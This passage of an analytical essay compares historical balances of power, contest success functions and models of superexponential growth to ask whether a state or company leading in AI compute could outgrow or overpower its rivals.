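| Soldiers for a major campaign | 600,000 against Chu, all from its own population | 600,000 against Russia, about half from allies |
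| Conquered territory | Became new districts of Qin | Hard to govern, with a guerrilla war in Spain |
| Defeated armies | Killed in large numbers | Often survived to fight again |

France depended on allies even though it alone, with about 25 million people, may well have had more inhabitants than all the Chinese states together. Napoleon needed his former enemies as allies, so France could not destroy their armies. Prussia and Austria supplied troops for the invasion of Russia and turned on France when the invasion failed. Britain, which had learned to borrow cheaply from its own public, could offer them money to change sides.

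Some historians think Napoleon defeated himself by attacking too many countries. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutrals and allies too, so the outcome depends on whether they attack in a sensible order. Qin took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next war.

Other scholars have explained the contrast by Europe's mountains and seas, by weapons that favoured the attacker in China, or by China's more uniform culture. Hui answers that large rivers and mountain ranges also separated the Chinese states, that swords and spears are unlikely to have helped attackers more than artillery did, and that Europeans also shared a common civilisation. These answers are reasonable but don't settle the matter, because the two cases differ in so many ways that almost any of the differences could have been decisive, and Hui chose the explanation knowing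 both outcomes. Hui does not claim that anyone could have predicted those outcomes, and warns against reading Europe's escape as a law of history.

The European balance also did little to protect small countries. After Prussia, Russia and Austria each strengthened their armies and administrations, they divided Poland among themselves, which kept any one of the three from getting too far ahead. Similarly, North's rivals in the growth model could let North share in dividing up West.

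### Land powers and sea powers

Levy has since narrowed the claim. He and William Thompson counted the alliances that great powers made over five centuries. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) reports that Europe's great powers systematically balanced against a land power that was close to dominating the continent. They did not do so against a weaker leading land power, or against sea powers that came just as close to dominating the oceans and world trade.

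Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that coalitions against the leading sea power became rarer and smaller when it held a larger share of the world's naval strength. Alliances with the leader were more frequent and larger than alliances against it. This is positive feedback, because the leader had more allies when it was stronger.

Their explanation is that sea powers mostly want access to markets and have little interest in taking territory from other great powers. A large navy far away mainly affects the terms on which a country trades, whereas a large army on the border can end the country's independence. *By Land or by Sea* (2025) adds that the Industrial Revolution favoured maritime states further by making commerce a much easier way to gain power than war, which destroys wealth.

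Sea powers could still do harm. As Hui points out, Britain used its industry and navy to build a worldwide empire. The other great powers could tolerate this because most of the people who lost their independence lived elsewhere. The alliances show what the strongest states felt threatened by, but they are a poor guide to what happened to everybody else.

A leader in AI compute might grow much as a sea power does, getting richer by selling services to its rivals' citizens and firms without taking anyone's land. If other states respond as they did to the Dutch and the British, many will sign contracts with it. The comparison fails if the leader can use its AI to threaten their home territory militarily, since that kind of threat led states to balance against land powers. But a company or state can gain great commercial strength before it makes such a threat, and its customers may depend on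 it by then.

### The United States after 1991

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States with far more military and economic power than any other country. No alliance formed against it, although Waltz expected new great powers to restore the balance before long and in 2000 still called the situation "unnatural". Monteiro recalls in *Unrest Assured* that William Wohlforth challenged the prevailing view in 1999 by arguing that the American lead would last for decades because it was too large for any other state to compete with.

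Wohlforth developed this argument with Stephen Brooks. According to a summary in *World Out of Balance* (2011), a journal special issue on their book of the same name, they held that other states were neither able nor willing to confront the United States. European countries chose to save money by cutting their defence budgets after the Cold War, and China did not want to provoke American countermeasures before it was ready. If Wohlforth and Brooks are right, a state's lead in power provokes resistance only up to a certain size, and a larger lead discourages resistance.

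Others thought states had no reason to balance against the United States because it did not threaten them. Levy and Thompson saw no puzzle, because the United States leads the maritime system, where balancing has been rare for centuries. These explanations overlap, and the American case alone cannot show which is right, because the United States was at once very strong, far from most other great powers and uninterested in annexing them.

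One of the two main replies from defenders of the theory was that balancing takes time. Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), conceded that no new great power had yet restored the balance, but argued that this did not mean nobody was balancing. Layne also cited the record of earlier hegemons, all of which provoked coalitions and lost to them. Levy and Thompson's work makes that record look less impressive if most of the defeated hegemons were land powers.

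The other reply was that states were "soft balancing", or trying to restrain American policy by measures short of a military alliance. Kaufman and colleagues report the objection that this is no different from ordinary diplomatic friction. If every disagreement with the leader counts as balancing, the theory can never be wrong, but it also no longer predicts that anyone will stop the leader. The appeal to patience has a similar weakness unless it gives a date by which balancing should occur.

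China has since become far stronger, but this may not count as balancing either. Hui observes that Waltz classes a state's economic and military buildup as balancing, even though the state may want that strength to expand. Scholars also disagree about whether American primacy has ended. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was neither bipolar (with two leading powers of similar weight) nor multipolar (with several). *The End of the American Era* replied that the United States was still the strongest country but no longer in a class of its own.

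Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, wrote that nobody should be surprised by how the world was reacting to Donald Trump's threats. Walt has long argued that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. On that view, American power was not enough to set off resistance until the United States changed how it used that power. But by then 35 years had passed since the Soviet collapse, which is long enough for a leading state to do a lot.

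### Where balances held

Balances were more likely to hold when rivals identified the most dangerous state while they could still resist it. Revolutionary France frightened its neighbours early because so many of its actions were new. Qin, by contrast, looked for decades like one of several ambitious states. A leader in AI that used the same methods as its competitors on a larger scale would be hard to single out, as Qin was.

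Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a balance is also easier to overturn when a state can use what it conquers to grow stronger. Qin could do this because it taxed and conscripted the people it conquered, while the early Habsburgs and French kings lost money on their wars. Scholars still disagree about whether conquest is profitable in modern economies, and a leader in compute may not need it.

A leading state was easier to stop when it depended on others. France needed its allies, and they deserted it, while Qin did not depend on any ally. A leading AI power that bought its chips abroad would be more like France.

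The leading state's aims affected whether others tried to stop it. Great powers joined forces against neighbours that seemed about to conquer them, but mostly left distant trading powers alone.

Finally, Europe had help from outside. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that states on the edges of the system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly intervened to restore a balance that the central states could no longer maintain. The Chinese states had no comparable outside powers to call on against Qin. If a contest over AI already involved every major power, there would be no outsiders left to restore the balance either.

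## Why a lead in resources may or may not win a contest

In Niou and Ordeshook's game, an actor with 51 per cent of the resources is certain to beat everyone else combined. In real contests the side with more resources sometimes loses, as when a larger army loses a battle or a richer company loses a market. How much a lead in compute helps therefore depends on the kind of contest and on how much of its compute each side is willing to commit, because the side with less may commit a larger share of it.

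### From effort to a chance of winning

Economists call the link between effort and winning a contest success function. If side 1 puts effort F1 into a contest and side 2 puts in F2, the most common version gives side 1 this chance of winning:

F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

The exponent m is the contest's decisiveness, meaning how strongly the outcome depends on which side puts in more. If the sides can divide the prize, the result can also represent side 1's share.

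If both sides put in equal effort, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever the value of m. If side 1 puts in twice as much as side 2, it wins about 59 per cent of the time when m is 0.5, 67 per cent when m is 1 and 89 per cent when m is 3. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), the economist Jack Hirshleifer noted that as m grows without limit, the side that puts in more becomes certain to win, which is what Niou and Ordeshook assumed. Polborn and Polborn set m at 2, making each side's chance proportional to the square of its strength.

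Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated m from records of real battles. For 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, the estimate is about 0.70, which would give an army with twice as many soldiers a 62 per cent chance of winning. For 188 observations from the Second World War, it is 3.42, and a side with twice the combat power would win 91 per cent of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the older data count soldiers and the newer data give only the ratio of the sides' combat power. But m plausibly changes with military technology. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had already made m higher than it was for the feudal levies of the Middle Ages.

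### Why the poorer side may catch up

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that the poorer side in a contest often gains ground on the richer one, because it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. We might otherwise expect the richer side to win more and so grow richer still.

In the model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. What they produce goes into a common pool, which they split according to the contest success function. *The Paradox of Power* (Luke Heley, 2022) sets out the equations. In the simplest case, each unit of productive effort yields one unit of income.

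Suppose the richer side has 120 units, the poorer side has 80, and m is 1. If they spend F1 and F2 on fighting, the pool is 200 − F1 − F2, and the richer side gets the fraction F1 / (F1 + F2) of it. When the richer side moves one more unit from production to fighting, its fraction of the pool rises by F2 / (F1 + F2)², but the pool shrinks by one unit, of which it would have received F1 / (F1 + F2). It should go on moving units until the gain equals the loss, which happens when

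F2 × pool = F1 × (F1 + F2)

The poorer side reasons the same way and stops when F1 × pool = F2 × (F1 + F2). Both conditions can hold only if F1 and F2 are equal. The pool must then equal the two sides' combined spending on fighting, so half of the 200 units go to fighting and each side spends 50.

Both sides choose the same amount of fighting because the conditions depend only on their total wealth, not on either side's own. That amount is 42 per cent of the richer side's resources and 63 per cent of the poorer side's. The richer side has 70 units left for production and the poorer side has 30. They share the pool of 100 equally, so each ends with 50. The poorer side has caught up completely, though both would have had more if neither had fought.

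The poorer side can match its rival only if it has enough resources to do so. With 200 units in total, each side would like to spend 100m / (1 + m) units on fighting, an amount that rises with m. The table shows the two sides' final incomes for a small gap and a large one.

| Starting resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 80 | 67 and 67 | 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 20 and 20 |
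| 160 and 40 | 67 and 67 | 61 and 49 | 77 and 21 | 84 and 15 |

When m is 1, a side with 40 units can't spend the 50 it would like to. It puts everything into fighting and produces nothing, but still reduces its rival's advantage from 4:1 to about 1.2:1. When m is 3, the advantage hardly shrinks, and when m is 4, it grows to about 5.5:1. This fits Hirshleifer's general conclusion that the richer side increases its relative advantage only if decisiveness is high enough. With 120 and 80 units, the poorer side can keep up until m passes 4.

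Higher productivity can even be a disadvantage. In a similar model, Skaperdas finds that the less productive side buys more weapons, because it gives up less output by doing so. When m is 1 and neither side runs out of resources, a side that is twice as productive as the other ends up with only about 41 per cent of the total. Skaperdas mentions the nomads of Central Asia, who repeatedly conquered richer and more settled states.

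An AI company or state that is behind could likewise put most of its chips into the contest while the leader uses most of its own to serve customers. But the paradox depends on production and fighting being separate activities. Serving customers earns an AI developer money for its next chips, and its research can improve both commercial and military systems. If the same work adds to a leader's income and its power, the leader has less need to choose between them, and the poorer side loses the advantage of trying harder. Skaperdas adds that greater resources generally bring more power when the sides dislike risk or when they produce different goods that complement each other.

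The model also assumes that everything either side produces can be captured. That may be nearly true of two states in an all-out war, but it is much less true of two companies whose customers have signed contracts and whose property the courts protect.

### Testing the paradox in a laboratory

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Participants chose between producing income and fighting over it. Some got a new random partner each round, while others kept the same partner throughout.

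The experimenters compared the choices with the Nash equilibrium and with cooperation, in which the pair fights less and earns more together. The choices were overwhelmingly closer to the Nash equilibrium, although they usually drifted a little towards cooperation. The drift was stronger among people who kept the same partner, and stronger by the sixteenth round than over the whole experiment. When one partner fought less than the equilibrium amount, the other tended to do so too. Durham and colleagues think this is consistent with people learning to cooperate.

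Economists have since cited the experiment as support for the paradox itself. It is good evidence that people respond to the model's incentives roughly as Hirshleifer expected. It doesn't show how decisive any contest outside the laboratory is, because the experimenters chose the contest success function. AI developers and governments are probably more like the participants who kept the same partner, since the same few face each other repeatedly. They may therefore fight somewhat less than the equilibrium amount, but the experiment gives little reason to expect much restraint.

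### When rivalry without a ruler lasts

Hirshleifer's first model covers a single division of income, but *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) asks when rivals can keep competing indefinitely without any one of them taking over. Hirshleifer defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Such a system can be orderly, but it is fragile. It lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (a low m) and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise it may turn into a hierarchy or into something with no structure, which Hirshleifer called "amorphy".

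A rough calculation shows why decisiveness (m) matters so much. Suppose two sides fight over the resources themselves, and each always puts half of what it has into fighting. One side starts with 60 per cent, or 1.5 times its rival's resources, and each round raises the ratio between them to the power of m. If m is 0.5, the larger side's share falls to 55 per cent after one round and 51 per cent after three. If m is 2, its share rises to 69 per cent after one round and 96 per cent after three. If m is 1, its share stays the same.

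Hwang's estimate for seventeenth-century Europe, 0.70, is on the stable side of this line, and Europe did stay divided. The estimate for the Second World War is far on the other side. But these figures describe single battles. A state that loses a battle may still raise another army or find an ally, so a war and its battles can differ greatly in how decisive they are.

Low incomes can end the rivalry even when both sides' incomes are equal. If the sides start with 120 and 80 units and m is 3, each ends with an income of 25, so neither survives if each needs 30. The minimum income for a leading AI developer is high, because it has to pay for training its next model. If rivals spend so much on competing that some can't afford to continue, fewer are left to limit one another's shares.

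### When weaker rivals give up

Freddie Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about large societies. In the model, many family lines or groups inherit power, invest in gaining more, and lose some over time. In every period they compete for a prize, and those with more power are more likely to win. The society can settle into equality, a dictatorship, or an oligarchy in which a few share power. Above a certain population, however, only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies are stable. Papazyan argues that this explains sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 "iron law of oligarchy", and that today's concentration of power will not correct itself.

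In an earlier version, *Power Consolidation in Groups* (2024), Papazyan traces the result to two assumptions. The first, which is standard in economics, is that each further increase in the speed of accumulating power is harder than the last, which slows everyone down. The second separates this model from the paradox of power: the contest success function, which gives each side's chance of winning, depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio.

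Hirshleifer proposed this difference form in 1989. Side 1's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(F1 − F2)))

where e is about 2.718 and k does the job of m. Under the ratio form with m at 1, a side with 20 units against 10 wins 67 per cent of the time, but a side with 200 against 190 wins only 51 per cent. Under the difference form, a lead of 10 units is worth the same in both cases, about 60 per cent if k is 0.04.

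The two forms imply opposite incentives for a weak side. The table shows how many percentage points one extra unit adds to a side's chance of winning when its opponent has 100 units.

| | From 1 unit to 2 | From 100 units to 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Difference form, k = 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

Under the ratio form, a side that is far behind gains more from an extra unit than one that is level, so it fights hard. Under the difference form, it gains almost nothing until it has nearly caught up, so it has little reason to spend. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The ratio form can also produce some of this effect when m is high. When m is 3, for example, each extra unit raises a weak side's chance of winning by more than the last one did, until that chance reaches one in three.

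In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The side that values the prize more spends about 66. The other side does best by spending nothing, and it still gets about 7 per cent of the prize. Under the ratio form, a side that spends nothing gets none of the prize if its opponent spends anything, so spending a little is always better than spending nothing.

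Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information, while the difference form suited contests in which the loser has somewhere to hide, information is poor, or the winner gets tired or distracted. Having somewhere to hide makes defeat less complete, but it also makes it more reasonable for the weaker side to stop competing, which could weaken rivalry as a limit on the leader's share.

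The number of actors in a society affects whether a small lead grows. When only two actors compete under the difference form, an extra unit of power adds the same amount to either one's chance of winning, so the leader has no stronger motive to invest than its rival. But if there are ten actors with a 10 per cent chance each, and one gets ahead and reaches 15 per cent, an extra unit adds about one and a half times as much to the leader's chance as it would to any other actor's. The leader then has reason to invest more than the others, which widens the gap. This example leaves out much of Papazyan's model, but it suggests why equality can survive among a few actors but break down among many.

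A few leading AI developers are a small society in this sense, so they might remain equally strong. If we also count all other firms and voters, the society is very large, and an oligarchy of equally strong developers is one of the outcomes that could last. Everyone else would then have little power, as in the earlier example of two firms that matched each other's growth.

It isn't clear which form fits AI better. Hwang tested both on the seventeenth-century battles, and the ratio form predicted 67.6 per cent of the results correctly, against 65.4 per cent for the difference form. The gap is small, and Papazyan is mostly concerned with political influence, which may work differently from battles. The actors in Papazyan's model live for only one period. The results still hold if the actors look some way ahead, but change if they are very patient. A government or company willing to accept years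 of losses to stay in the race might not be discouraged so easily.

### How decisive contests over AI might be

There is no record of past conflicts between advanced AI systems from which to estimate m, but models of new technology can suggest what would raise or lower it.

In *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, Andrew Lohn (2026) studied what happens when only one side has a powerful new option. In ordinary rock, paper, scissors, each player wins half the time on average if draws count as half a win. Lohn gave one player a fourth move, dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. That player's chance of winning rises only to 55.6 per cent.

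The gain is small because the opponent adapts by playing scissors more often to guard against dynamite. The player with dynamite takes advantage of this by playing rock more often, and plays dynamite no more often than any single move was played in the original game. In larger games the gain can be even smaller. In one game with seven moves, dynamite beats three of the opponent's moves and loses to one, but the player who has it has only about a 51.4 per cent chance of winning.

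Lohn also gave the opponent a weaker dynamite that beats two moves instead of three. If it beats one pair of moves, the side with the stronger dynamite keeps a slightly smaller advantage. If it beats another pair, the side with the weaker dynamite is more likely to win, because those moves matter most. By analogy, a rival that is behind on most measures of AI ability could still compete if its systems were good at countering the leader's.

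If dynamite beats rock, paper and scissors, a player who alone has it wins every round. Removing the last countermove therefore raises the leader's chance of winning from 55.6 to 100 per cent. For compute-driven power, the number of things a leader's AI does better may matter less than whether its rivals still have any effective response.

To counter a new capability, rivals also have to know about it. In Lohn's game, both players know exactly what dynamite can do. If the opponent doesn't know about it and keeps playing the three old moves equally often, the other player can use dynamite every time and win two rounds out of three. A secret capability is more valuable than a known one until the opponent works out what happened.

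Speed can make a small advantage decisive. Suppose the two players in the original dynamite game play 100 rounds, and whoever wins more rounds wins the whole contest. The player with dynamite then has about an 88 per cent chance of winning. AI systems that attacked and defended computer networks could get through many rounds before people on the losing side had developed a response. If each round took months, the loser would have time to copy the new weapon or find a counter to it.

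The balance between attack and defence also affects who wins. Suppose an attacker puts in twice as much effort as a defender, but each unit of defence counts for as much as three units of attack. The attacker wins 40 per cent of the time if m is 1 and only 23 per cent if m is 3. High decisiveness helps the side whose effort counts for more in total, which need not be the side with more compute. If each unit of attack instead counted for as much as three units of defence, the attacker would win 86 per cent of the time when m is 1 and more than 99 per cent when m is 3.

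Whether AI favours defence may change over time. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the engineer Eric Drexler expects provably secure software fairly early, because AI is advancing quickly at programming and proving theorems. Defensive weapons in overwhelming numbers would come last, since they require much greater manufacturing capacity. Until then, a state might have well-protected computers and still be open to physical attack. Drexler thinks states could race to build offensive weapons at first and turn to defence later.

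Drexler mainly argues that no state can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race. New methods keep reducing the amount of compute that a given ability requires, so a state that leads in chips may not stay ahead in ability. A rival may also know more than anyone suspects. Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that was inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. And systems that do well in controlled conditions often fail against an enemy.

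This kind of uncertainty reduces the value of a lead. Suppose a leader puts in twice as much effort as its rival in a contest where m is 3, so it would normally win 89 per cent of the time. If there is an even chance that its advantage will be worth nothing in a real conflict, its overall chance of winning falls to 69 per cent, about what it would be if m were 1.

But one side can still win everything in a contest whose outcome was uncertain. Uncertainty gives cautious leaders a reason not to start a conflict, and Drexler uses it to argue for mutual inspection and cooperation on defence. But uncertainty doesn't limit how much the winner takes if a conflict happens anyway, and it won't restrain a leader who wrongly feels sure of winning.

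Drexler also accepts that one side could eventually get far enough ahead to dominate the other, and that both might see this coming. The side that expected to lose might then take extreme measures. One possibility Drexler mentions is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere off the other side's coast, which could destroy the electronics in its data centres without directly killing anyone.

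## When a growing lead outruns the catching-up of rivals

A side with fewer resources can fight harder or look for allies, but neither helps much if the leader avoids fighting and grows until its rivals no longer matter. Whether a leader can do this depends on how its growth rate changes with size and how fast its rivals can copy what it has learnt.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Two economies that grow exponentially at the same percentage rate keep the same ratio of sizes, so neither one's share changes.

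Now suppose that an economy twice as large also grows at twice the percentage rate. If Y is its size and k is a constant, its growth rate is kY, so the amount it adds per unit of time is

dY/dt = kY²

This is easiest to solve by looking at 1/Y, which falls at the constant rate k. It starts at 1/Y0, where Y0 is the economy's starting size, so at time t it is 1/Y0 − kt. Turning that upside down gives

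Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. It is a kind of superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. The table shows how economies of sizes 2 and 1 grow when k is 1.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger one's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
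| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

At time 0.5, the formula makes the larger economy infinite, while the smaller one has reached 2. No real economy will grow to infinity, so the formula can only describe the period before some limit stops the acceleration.

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, half a unit of time later. That delay never changes, but output grows by a larger and larger factor during it. Tom Davidson of Forethought gives an example in years. If one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both later grow fast enough to double their output every two years, the leader's output doubles seven times in those 14 years, making it 128 times the other's.

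A gap can widen like this without growth becoming infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies AI systems that help build their own successors. Their capability could become infinite in a finite time only if the time per round of improvement shrank towards zero fast enough, which Ord thinks very unlikely. But suppose each round takes a year and adds the square of a developer's current capability. A developer that starts at 2 goes to 6, 42 and 1,806. A rival that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6 and 42. The rival is always one year behind, but the leader goes from having 2 times the rival's capability to 3, 7 and 43 times.

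Ord finds it plausible that the rounds will eventually get as short as they can. Growth would then become a very fast exponential, and later flatten out near some ceiling. The ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's would widen only while the rounds were still getting shorter, but it could still become large. If capability doubles every month during the fast exponential, for example, a rival six months behind has one sixty-fourth of the leader's capability. The rival would catch up at the ceiling, unless the leader had used the intervening time to stop it.

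### Whether AI would make growth speed up

A country today can reinvest its output in machines but can't use it to produce more adult workers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains how AI and robots could change this. If output can produce workers as well as machines, doubling both roughly doubles output, and an economy could grow far faster than today's.

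That alone would not let a leader outgrow its rivals, because growth of this kind is still exponential. For the growth rate to keep rising, the new workers also have to improve technology. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the condition

λ/φ + β > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines, including AI workers, rises by 1 per cent. λ/φ is roughly the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1 per cent, and it is smaller when new ideas are harder to find. Using estimates of how quickly ideas have become harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that β need only exceed 0.68, which implies that λ/φ is about 0.32. If β is 1, as economists often assume, doubling both machines and research spending would eventually multiply output by about 2.5.

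AI research could have a similar feedback loop, in which better software does more research on the same chips. Progress can sustain itself if doubling research effort at least doubles software quality. In 2025, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that software alone could keep progress accelerating. The estimates were higher for improving chip technology (65 per cent) and for producing more chips (80 per cent).

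Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that software has to improve in two ways at once. AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. It must also do more work per unit of compute, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly over those tasks. Each kind of improvement has a rate of return on research, and progress speeds up only if both returns are above 1. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency.

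An efficiency return of 1.07 is barely enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, a doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the rate of progress by only about 5 per cent. But the return could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52, and at 0.45 each doubling would cut the rate by about a third. Acceleration became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of the simulations. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or training could still stop the acceleration.

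Feedback from the rest of the economy could make up for weak feedback in software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which AI takes over all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth still becomes infinite within six years. Trammell and Korinek reviewed earlier models and found that automating production reliably raises growth a great deal, while automating research alone may not.

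Many economists doubt that any of this will happen soon. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of essential tasks, so the scarcest ones, which they call weak links, limit total output. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, and its output is ten divided by the sum of 1/x across tasks, where x is how much of each task it does. With one unit of each, output is 1. If machines do a thousand times as much of five tasks, output only doubles. With nine tasks, it rises to 9.9, and it reaches 1,000 only when machines do the tenth as well. Workers freed from the other tasks could help with the last one, but only up to a point. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

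In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060.

Weak links would give rivals time to catch up. In the ten-task example, a leader that has automated nine tasks produces about five times as much as a rival that has automated five. The leader then makes almost no further progress until it automates the last task, and in the meantime the rival can copy the four it lacks. But if the leader automates the last task before the rival catches up, its output jumps a hundredfold.

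Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 401 ordinary Americans and 159 specialists: 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or in policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5 per cent a year, compared with around 2 per cent in standard forecasts.

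80,000 Hours replies that most economic models implicitly treat AI as a tool that complements human workers, and that explosive growth is hard to avoid in a model where robots can replace those workers. So the disagreement is largely about how complete automation will be. Erdil and Besiroglu thought there was about an even chance that this century would see widespread automation followed by growth of 30 per cent a year or more.

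### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson's 2025 post for Forethought starts from the case of hyperbolic growth, in which each country grows faster as its economy gets larger. In that case, the country with the largest economy will eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this and considers four economic and political objections.

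Trade is the most obvious check on a growing lead. Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. Suppose the United States has 25 per cent of world output and five other economies have 15 per cent each. If none of the six trade with one another and all grow hyperbolically, the US share eventually passes 80 per cent, then 90, and keeps rising. If the other five trade with one another, they grow as a single economy that starts with 75 per cent of world output, and by the time they have grown tenfold, the United States has less than 5 per cent.

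A trading bloc is an unusually easy way to resist a leader. Its members profit from the trade itself, so they are much less tempted to leave the work to others than they would be in a military alliance. To outgrow such a bloc, the leader must have more than half of world output. Niou and Ordeshook's game has the same threshold, although a trading bloc involves no fighting.

Davidson thinks the leading AI country could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and a similar eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 72 per cent and China to 67 per cent. This is weak evidence about AI because it is a single case over four centuries, mostly before the steam engine. But the United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half of world output and could form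 a bloc.

The next objection is that no country can supply itself with everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require essential steps in several countries, and the machines that print the finest patterns come from one Dutch company, ASML. Davidson replies that even if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If growth is fast enough, the leader could recover within weeks. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

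That reply assumes both sides lose the same share of their output. If a leader with 60 per cent of output lost two-thirds of it while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would be left with equal amounts and the leader would no longer have a majority. The outcome depends largely on which side controls the supplies that are hardest to replace.

A bloc might also hesitate because of the precedent it would set. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer not to start, much as the weaker members of a junta may leave its leader alone because they fear one another.

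Davidson suggests that people might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make binding promises, but puts more weight on two other replies. Members of a bloc may share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group within it could use to justify a further split. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent a split. The last reply is persuasive, but in the route that Davidson considers most likely, the United States and its allies outgrow authoritarian countries by restricting access to AI, and those allies would have no common government to hold them together.

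The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology that already existed. AI companies reveal a lot by selling their products, since rivals can train models on the outputs. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more compute to answer. Davidson thinks even this graph made such systems much easier to reproduce.

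Keeping technology secret would also be expensive. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by helping, say, German manufacturers build robots in Germany. Each sale would make the United States richer but reduce its future share of the world economy. A government that wanted to outgrow everyone else would have to forbid many of these sales against its own companies' wishes. Davidson thinks this would take a very large, coordinated effort, perhaps by that bloc of allies or by a small group that had seized power.

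If a country got far ahead, its lead might be temporary, because others would catch up once technology reached its limits. Davidson points out that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that took most of the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead. It isn't clear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

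### How fast rivals would have to copy

Copying can hold the ratio between leader and follower steady even when the leader grows faster on its own. In the exponential case, suppose the leader grows at 10 per cent a year and the follower would grow at 4 per cent without copying. Each year the follower also copies enough to close 3 per cent of the gap. The leader will settle at three times the follower's size. The gap is then twice the follower's size, so copying adds 6 percentage points to the follower's growth and brings it to 10 per cent. If the follower falls below a third of the leader's size, copying adds more than 6 points and the follower grows faster than the leader.

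In the hyperbolic case, let L be the leader's size, F the follower's, and d the speed of copying:

dL/dt = kL²

dF/dt = kF² + d(L − F)

If R is the ratio L/F, these equations imply that R grows at the rate

(R − 1)(kF − d)

Without copying, the follower's growth rate would be kF. While the copying speed d is higher than this, the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's falls, and when the two are equal, the ratio holds steady. But kF rises as the follower grows, so any fixed copying speed eventually becomes too slow. With starting sizes of 2 and 1, k at 1 and d at 3, the ratio first falls from 2 to about 1.55, then returns to 2 by time 0.45 and reaches 4.7 by time 0.49. Without copying, it would have been 11 and 51 at those times, so copying delays the leader's pulling away but doesn't prevent it.

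The result is different if copying speeds up as the leader grows. If d equals cL, where c is a constant, the ratio settles at k/c. For example, if c is half of k, a leader that is twice the follower's size stays twice its size, however fast both grow.

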